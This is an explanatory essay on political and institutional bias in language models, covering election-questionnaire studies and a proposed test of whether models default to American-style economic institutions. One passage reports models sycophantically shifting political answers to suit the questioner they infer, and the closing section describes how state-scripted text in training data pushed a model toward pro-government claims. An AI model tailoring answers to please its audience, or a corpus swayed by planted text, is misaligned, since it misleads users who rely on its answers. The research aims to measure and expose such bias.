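Germany is the obvious place to look for a preference for coordinated institutions, and there are many German tests. Most use the Wahl-O-Mat, an official website that asks voters whether they agree with a list of political statements and compares their answers with the parties'. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) put the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election to GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, five times each. On average, the models' answers agreed 79 percent with the Greens, 77 percent with the Social Democrats and 76 percent with the Left Party. Agreement was 47 percent with the Christian Democrats, 45 percent with the free-market FDP and 28 percent with the far-right AfD.

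The scoring gives half a point when one side is neutral, so someone who answered "neutral" to everything would agree 50 percent with any party that took a clear position on every statement. The models therefore leaned clearly towards the left-of-centre parties and away from the AfD, while their 47 percent agreement with the Christian Democrats was close to neutral. Getting these answers also took some prompting. DeepSeek V3 claimed to be neutral until the researchers asked it to act as a voter, and that role may itself introduce opinions.

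The leftward lean has appeared in other models and datasets. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) found what it calls a left-green tendency in every model it tested, although telling a model to answer as a particular politician could change its positions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) broke answers down by policy area and found that they favoured an expanded welfare state and opposed "liberal economic policy".

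Asking in German did not make the answers detectably more coordinated in these tests. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) put the same 38 statements to open models, now old, in German and in English. On a scale where 0 percent is the centre of the German parliament and 100 percent its far end, the average model stood 13.5 percent to the left in German and 15.0 percent in English. Size made a bigger difference than language, with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaging 9 percent and the largest ones 22 percent. One model gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English, so some of the difference between languages may come from how often a model answers neutrally.

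Models' questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to how they vote on real proposals. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire for voters and candidates, with their votes on 48 Swiss referendums. On the questionnaire, the models agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with the centre party, Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte more than with the Social Democrats, by 22 percentage points. Two models voted against nearly everything, including Grok 4.20, which rejected 45 of the 48 proposals, whether they came from the left or the right.

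The centrism may reflect memorized results rather than moderate views. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums. These took place between March 2021 and March 2026, so it could have learned many of the results in training. Centre parties are often on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that had memorized the results would look centrist. Testing a model on referendums held after its training data ends would show which explanation is right.

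Models that lean left do not necessarily recommend left-wing parties to voters. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to them. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29 percent of them, while a standard formula based on experts' ratings of the parties recommended it to 19 percent. For the Left Party, the figures were 2 and 5 percent. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats or the FDP. The model may have misjudged where those parties stand, which would be an error about German politics rather than a political preference.

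Chatbots from different developers give different forecasts of what German parties would do in office. For *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, a briefing from the economic research institute DIW, Fratzscher (2026) asked five chatbots to simulate four possible federal governments and compare them on 37 indicators. SuperGrok rated an AfD government the most effective on 24 of them. The only other chatbot to rank it first on any indicator was DeepSeek, which expected it to reduce immigration the most. SuperGrok relied mainly on the AfD's own documents, while the others cited mostly research institutes and international organisations. Fratzscher suspects deliberate distortion by SuperGrok's makers. The choice of sources fits that suspicion but doesn't establish it, though it does show that a model's economic judgement can depend heavily on the sources it draws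 on.

### The missing statements

None of the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements concerns works councils, codetermination or sectoral bargaining, the institutions that distinguish Germany from the United States. This is probably because the statements are meant to cover issues that divide the parties, and the main German parties do not campaign on abolishing works councils. The closest statement is about legally restricting the right to strike in critical infrastructure companies. This would affect how much pressure unions can exert, but not whether they bargain for a whole industry or with one employer at a time. Another statement concerns the statutory gender quota for company boards, which affects who sits on a board but not whether employees elect any of its members.

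Several of the economic statements would replace coordination between unions and employers with legislation. One proposes a 35-hour week by law for all employees. In the western German metal industry, the union won a 35-hour week through strikes and negotiations with employers, and it took effect in 1995. Another proposes a minimum wage of 15 euros by 2026, a figure that comes from politicians rather than the commission of unions and employers. A model that agrees with both statements moves to the left on the Wahl-O-Mat and, if anything, further from how Germany usually settles pay and working hours. Smartvote has a similar item on a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Switzerland, another coordinated economy, has no national minimum wage, and its voters rejected one in 2014.

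American tests have the opposite gap. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) measured models' political values by making them choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from 150 policy proposals, all specific to the United States. The models clustered together in a way that fits earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. But a model could score as strongly left-wing on such a test by picking the more generous American option each time, without being asked whether employees should elect half the board.

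## How to build a test from the distinction, with a worked example

No published test of language models appears to use the varieties of capitalism framework, so a researcher studying a model's default type of economy has to build one. The nearest template is the audit by Wang and Suresh. A test of whether a model defaults to a liberal or a coordinated economy can use the same method, but it has to add company boards and works councils. It also needs separate questions for the institutions the model assumes, its framing and its policy lean.

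### Why the answers should be open-ended

The easiest test would be a questionnaire with statements such as "Employees should elect half the board" and four levels of agreement. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) shows why that is risky. It used the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. When ten models received the statements and options without an instruction that forced a choice, even the most compliant model failed to choose for about a quarter of the statements. Most earlier studies had added such an instruction.

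Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so the multiple-choice format may itself encourage agreement.

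Those models are obsolete, but newer ones have similar problems. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the statements under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other settings. The scores changed considerably with these settings, and also when a model could write out its reasoning before choosing. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) ranked five models in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order when the language changed from English, although some pairs had nearly equal scores to begin with.

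Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. The models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the prompt began with "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the prompt gave no identity and the models were asked to describe the likely questioner, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of responses, often because of the multiple-choice format.

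Questionnaires can still show a broad direction. All five models in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study were left of centre on the economic scale in all three languages. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) defend the fixed format in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* on the grounds that free text would have been impractical for the more than 260 million responses they collected. A test of institutional defaults needs only a few thousand answers per model, so that reason doesn't apply.

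### Items for assumed institutions

In these items, a user describes a practical problem without naming a country. The coder records which country's rules the answer uses and scores the answer by that country's type of economy. If the answer doesn't point to a particular country, the coder scores it only when the rule it uses exists in just one type of economy.

| Domain | Message | Liberal answer (L) | Coordinated answer (K) |
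|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | "I've been at a firm with 80 staff for three years. My manager dismissed me today and won't say why. What can I do?" | The employer needs no reason, so look for discrimination or retaliation (US) | Ask whether the works council had a hearing, and sue within three weeks (Germany) |
| Welfare | "I broke my leg at home and can't work for five weeks. Who pays me?" | Saved-up leave or private disability insurance (US), or modest statutory sick pay (UK) | The employer pays full wages (Germany), or health insurance pays about two thirds after three days (Japan) |
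| Corporate governance | "Our company has grown to 2,500 employees. Who elects the board?" | Shareholders elect all of it (US, UK) | Employees elect half the supervisory board (Germany) |
| Regulation | "I'm a trained baker and want to open a bakery. What do I have to register with or join?" | Public authorities only, since trade associations are optional (US, UK) | The crafts register, which normally requires a master's certificate, and the chamber of crafts (Germany) |

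An answer about dismissal that says only that the employer must have a reason counts as neither type, because that is true in both Britain and Germany. An answer about boards doesn't count as coordinated just because it says directors must consider employees' interests, since British directors must do so too.

Japan needs a separate answer key because, although it is a coordinated economy, its shareholders elect the whole board and bakers don't have to join a chamber. An answer that gives the Japanese rules on those two items shows that the model has guessed the country, but it can't show a preference for coordinated institutions. A better item for Japan is how a company should decide its annual pay rise, because many Japanese unions bargain with single firms but coordinate their demands in a national spring wage round.

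### Items for framing

To measure framing, the user asks for a general explanation, and the coder records which arrangement the answer presents as normal. If the answer presents both as equally normal, the coder records "neither."

| Domain | Message | Liberal framing (L) | Coordinated framing (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | "Explain to new managers how private companies set pay." | Each firm decides, and industry agreements are an exception | Industry agreements are the usual starting point, and some firms stay outside |
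| Welfare | "Explain to a school class where people's income comes from after they retire." | Savings and employers' plans come first, with a public pension as a floor | Earnings-related social insurance comes first, with savings as a supplement |
| Corporate governance | "What is a company board, and who sits on it?" | Shareholders' representatives, with employee members as a foreign peculiarity | Shareholders' and employees' representatives, with shareholder-only boards as a variant |
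| Regulation | "Where do technical standards for machines come from?" | The most successful firm's design wins in the market, and committees play a minor part | Industry associations negotiate standards in committees, and market contests are rarer |

These items also work when the user names a country. The coder then counts how often answers about Germany make unprompted comparisons to the United States, and how often answers about the United States make unprompted comparisons to Germany. If a model explains German boards by how they differ from American ones but never does the reverse, it treats the American board as normal, even if all its facts are right.

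### Items for policy lean

Simply asking whether employees should sit on boards would mostly measure whether the model leans left or right, so in half of the policy items the liberal option should be the more left-wing one. In each item, the user describes a problem, sets out two proposals and asks for a recommendation, and the model can reject both.

| Domain and problem | Liberal proposal (L) | Coordinated proposal (K) | Further left |
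|---|---|---|---|
| Labour: low pay in cleaning | A high legal minimum wage, with each firm setting everything above it | No legal minimum, and an industry agreement that keeps pay rises below productivity growth | Liberal |
| Welfare: a recession hits a factory | Layoffs, with brief unemployment benefits | Shorter hours for everyone, with a public fund replacing part of the lost pay | Coordinated |
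| Corporate governance: a family firm fears a takeover | Stay open to bids and give every employee shares | Exchange shareholdings with its bank and suppliers to block bids | Liberal |
| Regulation: accidents on building sites | Fewer rules, with insurers charging dangerous firms more | Binding rules that employers and unions write and enforce together | Coordinated |

A model that always chose the more left-wing proposal would recommend two liberal and two coordinated ones, and so would a model that always chose the more right-wing proposal. Only a model that favored coordination itself would choose the coordinated proposal all four times. Scoring the same four answers by the last column gives a separate left-right result.

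The labels in that column are debatable, since giving employees shares also appeals to some conservatives. People with different political views should therefore rate the proposals before any model is tested on them. Simulated raters would be cheaper but may be unreliable. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 text-generating models answer a workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The answers looked plausible, but the best model did no better than a simple statistical simulation fitted to other respondents' answers. In five of ten product lines, the newest model scored below an earlier one.

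If a model recommends something else, such as more government inspectors, the coder should record the answer in a third category, "state". *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020* reviews Vivien Schmidt's objection that Hall and Soskice's scheme obscures the role of the state, and a separate category keeps that role visible. Finally, the proposals should come with randomly varied forecasts for jobs and prices, as in Chupilkin's experiment. Otherwise a model might choose short-time work only because it expects lower unemployment.

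### Crossing countries with languages

Each item has three versions, one that names no country, one that names a country with a liberal economy and one that names a country with a coordinated economy. Half of the liberal versions name the United States and half the United Kingdom, which helps to separate an American default from a liberal one. The coordinated versions name Germany or Japan. All three versions run in English, German and Japanese, so some users ask about American law in German and others about German law in English.

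Each form has 20 items and each item has five wordings, so every combination of condition and language yields 100 answers per form. Nine combinations and three forms make 2,700 answers per model.

The results from prompts that don't name a country show whether a model uses language as a clue to where the user lives. If it gives mostly liberal rules in English and coordinated ones in German and Japanese, it is probably inferring location from language, which is often sensible. If it gives mostly American rules in all three languages, no plausible guess about location explains the result, because very few people who write in Japanese work under American law.

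The named-country conditions show whether the prompt's language still affects the answer when the prompt specifies the country. For example, a model might describe German dismissal law correctly when asked in German but describe American law when asked the same question in English.

Switzerland would be a useful extra case because one country has official terms in four languages. When Barmettler put the Swiss referendums to models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, GPT-5.4's votes matched across all four languages 98 percent of the time, while Mistral Large's matched only 50 percent of the time. Questions about Swiss labour law could test whether a model's answers about institutions also change with the language, since the correct answer would be the same in all four.

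### Translations and wordings

One awkward translation could cause a difference between English and German results. Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked for this by replacing the official Spanish and French questionnaires with new machine translations. Of the 13 differences between languages that were robust to the choice of statements, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. Rewording affected the results more. In one case, GPT-3.5 stood 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but the gap vanished when they reworded both versions. A new test should therefore use two independent translations and several wordings in every language, including English.

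*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much wording matters. In the study, 11 models wrote passages arguing for, arguing against and staying neutral on 14 political topics in 16 languages, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12 percent. But 88 percent of all the variation occurred between prompts that shared a model, a language and a topic. Some of this was probably error in the automatic scoring, which was only moderately good at distinguishing individual passages for and against. Even if wording caused only half of the variation between such prompts, a test with one wording per item would be unreliable.

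The effect of language in that study also depended heavily on the topic, so a researcher can't correct German results by subtracting a fixed amount, and should report results for labour, welfare, governance and regulation separately.

The test messages should resemble real ones. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real requests to produce about 2.5 million writing tasks. Templates make it easy to produce many prompts, but they can distort the result. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026), people ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Model-written prompts based on real examples did as well as real prompts, with mean ranks of 1.26 and 1.25, while templates came last at 1.53. When the supposed user was neutral, templates also made a model appear to lean further than the model-written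 prompts did.

For labour law, a researcher could collect questions from advice forums, have a model write variants, and then ask a lawyer from each country to remove clues to where the question came from, such as currencies and job titles. Half of the messages should come from employees and half from managers, because models adapt to the person asking. A test with only employees might find more support for works councils than one with only managers.

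Choosing the topics by hand creates another bias. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reduces it by using every motion on which the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments voted in a given period. This test could similarly use every topic in an official German guide for new employers and in an American one. A list from only one country would miss topics that only the other regulates.

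### The commitment rate and the default index

Two numbers summarise the answers to any form in any condition. If L of N answers are liberal and K are coordinated, then the commitment rate C and the default index B are:

C = (L + K) / N

B = (L − K) / (L + K)

C ranges from 0 to 1. B is 1 if every committed answer is liberal, −1 if every one is coordinated, and 0 if the two are equally common.

In an invented example, a model gives 100 English answers to the assumed-institution items when no country is named. Of these, 42 use liberal rules and 14 use coordinated ones. The other 44 include 20 that ask which country is meant, 13 that compare countries, 9 that stay general and 2 that use French rules. Then C = (42 + 14) / 100 = 0.56, and B = (42 − 14) / (42 + 14) = 0.50. Just over half of the answers use liberal or coordinated rules, and three quarters of those are liberal. The formula has a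 small flaw, because the two French answers adopt a definite set of rules but don't count towards C.

The test needs both B and C. A second invented model gives 6 liberal answers, 2 coordinated ones and 92 others, so its B is also 0.50, but its C is only 0.08. The chance that a user receives liberal rules without asking for them is C(1 + B) / 2, which is 42 percent for the first model and 6 percent for the second.

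The third measure is the share of answers that apply another country's rules after the user has named a country. It applies only to the assumed-institution items. Suppose the first model makes this mistake in 4 of 100 answers about liberal economies and 11 of 100 about coordinated ones, for error rates of 0.04 and 0.11. Of the 11, 7 use American or British rules and 4 use those of another coordinated economy, such as Austrian deadlines for a German worker. The 7 are the best evidence that the liberal default persists after the user has ruled it out. Mistakes about the right country's law, such as an outdated notice period, need a separate count.

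### How sure a researcher can be of B

If all the committed answers were independent, the standard error of B would be √((1 − B²) / (L + K)). In the invented example this is √(0.75 / 56) = 0.12, so an approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.27 to 0.73. But the 100 answers come from only 20 items. If the five wordings of an item always produced the same kind of answer, the 56 committed answers would carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 0 to 1.

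The uncertainty lies between these extremes, and resampling can estimate it. A computer draws 20 items at random from the original 20, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all five wordings of each item together. It calculates B for this set, then repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. The interval also shows whether a few items produce the whole result. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study, five statements accounted for 57 percent of the total economic movement between English and Spanish.

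A claim about chatbots in general requires resampling the models as well as the items, as Wang and Suresh did, while keeping the different language versions of each item together. A claim about one named model requires resampling only the items, plus a few repeated runs to measure random variation in the model's answers.

### What would count as neutral

A model that scored B = 0, which a researcher might regard as the neutral result, would often serve users badly. Suppose 80 percent of the people who ask in English live in liberal economies and 20 percent in coordinated ones. If the model gave each type of answer half of the time, only 50 percent of users would get rules from their own type of economy, compared with 80 percent if it always gave liberal rules.

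Matching the users' locations also works poorly, though it sounds fairer. A model that gave liberal rules to a random 80 percent of users and coordinated rules to the rest would have a B of 0.6. It would choose the right type for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of them. Always guessing "liberal" would be right for 80 percent, but it would fail the same fifth of users every time. Outside researchers also rarely know where a chatbot's users live.

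A model can avoid the choice by asking for the country. With the invented error rates of 0.04 and 0.11, a model that always asked, and always got a reply, would give about 95 percent of these users their own country's rules. Asking requires an extra message from the user, so it makes more sense for a question about a dismissal with a three-week deadline than for one about what a pension is. For questions with legal consequences, the goal should be a low C when the prompt names no country and a low error rate when it does. If C is zero, B is undefined, which isn't a defect.

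Two models can also behave very differently and both have a B of zero. One might give liberal rules on ten items and coordinated rules on ten others, regardless of wording. Another might switch at random between liberal and coordinated rules when the same item is reworded. Debevc and colleagues make a similar point about the Political Compass, where the smallest models' scores near the centre may reflect weak or random responses instead of moderate views. Reporting how often a model's answers agree across the five wordings of an item would distinguish the two cases.

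Framing and policy lean need other standards. For framing, a researcher can check how common an arrangement is, such as consultation before mass layoffs. Policy lean has no correct value of B, because people disagree about which institutions are better. A researcher can report which way a model leans and whether it gives the other side's best arguments, but shouldn't mark the lean as an error.

### Human and model coders

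Seven models would produce 18,900 answers, several times as many as Wang and Suresh's annotator labelled. Wang and Suresh used a human annotator because a model might apply its own institutional assumptions when labelling. That is a serious concern here, since a model that treats works councils as unusual may fail to flag answers that present them that way.

The evidence supports some caution about using models as coders. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and the rate exceeded 65 percent in some set-ups for tasks that classified ideology or framing. With 100 human labels and no model labels, false positives fell to around 10 percent, but a sample that small misses many real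 effects. Current models are more capable than those tested, but capability explained only a small part of the differences in the risk of a wrong conclusion.

Comparing languages makes the problem worse. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists earlier findings that model judges favour the first answer, longer answers and answers from their own model family, and are less reliable in languages with fewer resources. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines whether judges prefer an answer because of its language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study in which model judges did worse than human annotators, especially on cultural common sense.

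A small coding error can change B noticeably. Suppose that in the invented example a model coder mistakes 5 of the 14 coordinated answers for general ones. K falls from 14 to 9 while L stays at 42, so B rises from 0.50 to 0.65. If the coder made this mistake only in English, the researcher would report a larger difference between English and German than exists.

Using a language model to code answers is safer when the question is simple. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to label whether a text agreed with a statement, and it matched human labels in at least 99 percent of cases. A model could therefore find the answers that name a country, while people code the framing items and a random sample of everything else in each language. Coders should not know which model wrote an answer. One coder from a liberal economy and one from a coordinated economy should code each answer for framing, because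 people easily overlook an assumption they share.

Using several model judges helps only partly. Amayuelas and colleagues used three to grade whether models treated opposite political requests equally. The judges' estimates of the share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 percent, but they agreed on which topics were most problematic. Comparisons between domains may therefore be more reliable than the level of B itself.

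*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) distinguishes quickly checking that labels look reasonable from testing whether they agree with a second measure of the same concept. For assumed institutions, the second measure could be a simple count of agencies and statutes from each country. For policy lean, the researcher should also check that B doesn't just follow the left-right score from the same items.

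### A checklist for reviewing someone else's test

- **Subject:** Do the items cover boards, industry-wide bargaining and training, or only the state against the market?
- **Forms:** Do the researchers report assumed institutions, framing and policy lean separately?
- **Keys:** Does each scoring key name a country and give the date of the law?
- **Commitment:** Do the results include the answers that asked, compared or stayed general, and could the models give such answers freely?
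- **Language:** Did the researchers vary the language and the named country independently, with more than one translation?
- **Wording:** Did they use several realistic wordings of each item, from both employees and managers?
- **Politics:** Is the liberal option the more left-wing one about half of the time?
- **Coders:** Did people who know both systems check the labels in every language, and how often did they agree?
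- **Uncertainty:** Do the intervals treat all the wordings of an item as one unit?
- **Claims:** Do the conclusions stay within the models, languages and dates of the test?

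## How training text favours one country's institutions

Language models learn most of what they know about employment law from text such as court rulings, law firms' websites and forum complaints. Much of this text doesn't name the country it is about. When a user's question doesn't name one either, the answer depends on which country's text the question most resembles and how much of that text the model was trained on.

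### A weighted average over countries

This can be described as a mixture. The chance that a rule appears in an answer is a weighted average over countries:

P(rule | question) = Σ P(country | question) × P(rule | country)

The first factor is the country's weight, the chance that the model treats the question as coming from there. The second is the chance that the model then states the rule. The Σ adds up the results for all countries. A model's answers can vary as if it calculated this sum, though it doesn't literally do so.

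The table applies the formula to "Can I be dismissed without a reason?", asked in English and in German. All the numbers are invented.

| Country | Weight in English | Weight in German | Chance of answering "generally yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Britain | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Germany | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Austria | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Switzerland | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

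In English, the sum is 0.665 + 0.020 + 0.004 + 0.008 + 0.008 = 0.705, so about 70 percent of answers are yes. In German, it is 0.038 + 0.001 + 0.040 + 0.080 + 0.040 = 0.199, or about 20 percent. The model has the same information about each country in both languages, and only the weights differ.

American law accounts for less than a fifth of the "yes" answers in German. Three fifths come from Austria and Switzerland, where employers generally need no particular reason for an ordinary dismissal.

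The weights depend on the amount of text from each country and on how well the question's wording fits that text. Suppose the user asks instead, "Can I be made redundant without a reason?", and British pages use "made redundant" 30 times as often as American ones. Odds of 7 to 2 in favour of the United States then become 60 to 7 in favour of Britain. One phrase can outweigh a large difference in the amount of text, but many questions contain no such phrase.

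Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested something close to this account by training small models from scratch on English-language news. Some models trained on articles with a header giving each article's web address, country and continent, while others trained on the same articles without headers. The test used 1,700 questions whose answers differ between two countries, such as which agency publishes the census. All the models received a header naming the country during the test. A model passed if it ranked each country's answer above the other's when the header named that country.

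Training with headers raised the pass rate from 6.0 to 7.8 percent at 1 billion parameters and from 21.4 to 24.1 percent at 3 billion. Headers therefore helped the models connect facts with countries, though tripling the model's size helped much more. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a whole continent out of the training data, headers didn't make up for the loss. This fits the formula, since a header can raise a country's weight but can't supply rules that are missing from the training data.

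They argue that models typically know the competing local facts and that their only failure is in choosing between them. Their results only partly support this, because even the best model failed on three quarters of the question pairs when a header named the country. A model that small may not know many of the answers.

### Where the text comes from

Most large training sets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes that there are no data on the geographic origin of Common Crawl's texts, so the evidence consists of rough proxies for origin.

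Researchers most commonly use the location of a web page's server as a substitute for the page's country of origin. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) checked 175,000 pages from C4, a filtered English version of Common Crawl, and found that 51.3 percent were hosted in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) did the same for five corpora and found most pages in the United States and most of the rest in other English-speaking countries. These figures probably overstate the American share, since a Munich law firm, for example, may rent a server in Virginia.

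*AboutMe* (2024) searched the "about" pages of English-language websites for place names and could assign at least one country to 63.2 percent of the sites. National domain endings such as .uk would have identified a country for only 10.38 percent. The United States and Britain accounted for the majority, followed by India, Canada, Australia, China and Germany. In a manual check, about four fifths of the sites with a country label belonged to the country they mentioned most.

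*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted pages from state-funded media, including public broadcasters such as the BBC, from FineWeb, a large open training corpus, and its multilingual companion. The sample is small, but the publisher's country is certain.

| Country | Pages in English | Pages in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.7 million | 208,000 |
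| United Kingdom | 6.35 million | 81,300 |
| Germany | 1.02 million | 2.49 million |
| Switzerland | 466,000 | 900,000 |
| Sweden | 51,800 | 1.65 million |
| Norway | 2,091 | 692,000 |

Adding Australia, Canada and Ireland brings the total for liberal economies to about 36 million English pages. Germany ranks highest of the ten coordinated economies, at seventeenth in English, so the ten together can't have more than about 10 million. These pages are a poor guide to the whole web because they never made up more than about 0.6 percent of the English corpus. More than half of the American pages come from Voice of America and its sister stations, which write for foreign audiences and have little reason to explain American dismissal law.

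The imbalance is also large in legal text. *Pile of Law* is an open collection of legal and administrative documents, which *MultiLegalPile* (2023) lists as 99 percent American and about 43 billion words long. The German-language court rulings in *MultiLegalPile*, from Germany and Switzerland together, contain 1.8 billion words. *Pile of Law* (2022) illustrates how such a gap arises. Its rulings from a single American board that hears federal employees' workplace injury claims contain about 64 million words, three times as many as its rulings from the European Court of Human Rights.

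Copyright law increases the American share of openly licensed collections, because works of the US federal government are generally in the public domain. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, takes its legal and government material mainly from American courts and agencies, along with British parliamentary debates. *The German Commons* (2025) collects 154 billion tokens of German text, including federal statutes. But a model that learns about works councils from German statutes still has to apply that knowledge to questions asked in English.

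### The phrases nobody has counted

Counting how often a corpus mentions each country's institutions would be a more direct measure. No published count of "at-will employment" or "works council" in a training corpus appears to exist, although making one would be easy. The free search tool available through infini-gram's *API Endpoint* counts any phrase in several open corpora, the largest of which has 4.6 trillion tokens.

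A raw count of phrases such as "at-will employment" and "works council" would be hard to interpret. American employee handbooks and job application forms repeat nearly the same sentence about at-will employment, so the phrase may appear often with little explanation. A page may also mention at-will employment only to explain that Britain doesn't have it. Counting "works council" would miss *Betriebsrat*, which many English texts about Germany leave untranslated.

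It would be more useful to count how often each phrase occurs on a page that also names a country. People writing about their own country's rules for readers at home seldom need to name it, whereas an English page about German works councils almost always mentions Germany. Suppose a corpus has 100 English pages on dismissal, 80 about American law and 20 about German law. If half of the American pages and one of the German pages leave out the country's name, Germany's share falls from 20 percent of all the pages to about 2 percent (1 of 41) of those that name no country. Those pages most resemble a question from a user who doesn't say which country they mean.

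If a model has read about German boards mainly in texts written for foreigners, it has also learned to describe them as foreign. This could explain some of the framing as well as the institutions the model assumes. Without counts of such texts, this is only a plausible guess.

### American spelling from the corpus to the answer

The best evidence on how a national default passes through the stages of training concerns spelling and vocabulary. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and looked for them at each stage. For longer passages, they developed a method that compares how often short word sequences appear in American and British books. It correctly classified 93 percent of 1,500 news passages as American or British.

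| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretraining corpora | American share of paired spellings | 73 to 87% |
| Six pretraining corpora | American share of paired vocabulary | 61 to 75% |
| 21 post-training datasets | American share of all paired forms | 76% overall, 65 to 90% by dataset |
| Nine tokenizers | Extra tokens for British vocabulary | 13 to 19% |
| Ten model versions | Prediction cost of British forms | Higher in all ten |
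| Ten models, asked for English | Answers classified as American | 66 to 79% |
| Ten models, asked for British English | Answers classified as American | 30 to 70% |

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. When it splits a British word into more tokens than its American counterpart, the British word takes slightly more computation to process. Developers also reuse tokenizers, so this difference can spread from one company's models to another's. StableLM 2, from a British developer, splits all the paired British and American words exactly as GPT-4 does.

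Nayeem and Rafiei compared the probabilities that language models assign to sentences differing only in regional form. The sentences in each pair had the same number of tokens, so the tokenizer couldn't explain the result. They tested five model families before and after post-training, and the gap in probability was larger afterwards in all five. Post-training might have caused the increase, but they didn't run a controlled experiment to test this.

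By the same classification method, 72 to 80 percent of the text in the six corpora was American, compared with 66 to 79 percent of the models' answers. The models seem to have reproduced the imbalance without magnifying it much. This comparison is loose because most of the developers have not published their training data, so the corpora stand in for it.

Asking for British English greatly reduced the American share for most of the models. GPT-4o's share fell from 79 to 45 percent on encyclopedic questions and from 77 to 35 percent on conversational ones. The share hardly changed for three small models, staying above 60 percent. Some of the remaining American share is probably measurement error, since the method also classified about a tenth of the BBC's news passages as American.

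However, spelling doesn't determine which country's institutions a text describes. An answer can use British spelling and still wrongly tell a worker in Leeds that employment is at will, while a research institute in Nuremberg may describe works councils in American spelling. The United States and Britain are also both liberal market economies, so even a perfect measure of their balance in the training data wouldn't show how much of it describes coordinated institutions. The study shows that a national imbalance can carry over from the training data to a model's answers, but it doesn't establish that this happens with rules about dismissal or company boards.

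Spelling might still indirectly affect which country's employment rules a model describes, if "labour law" in a question makes it draw more on British or Australian rules than "labor law" does. Nayeem and Rafiei removed questions containing regional forms, so their experiment can't show whether this happens. Asking the same employment question in both spellings would test it.

### Changing the text and watching the answers

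All of this evidence is correlational. The closest causal evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models*, a study of propaganda by Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for wording from Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread by copying.

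The researchers then further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news with similar dates and topics, or general web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two sets had weaker effects. When the models were asked whether China is an autocracy, the answer was yes from the original model and the one trained on general web pages, but the answer from the one trained on scripted news was that China is a democratic country.

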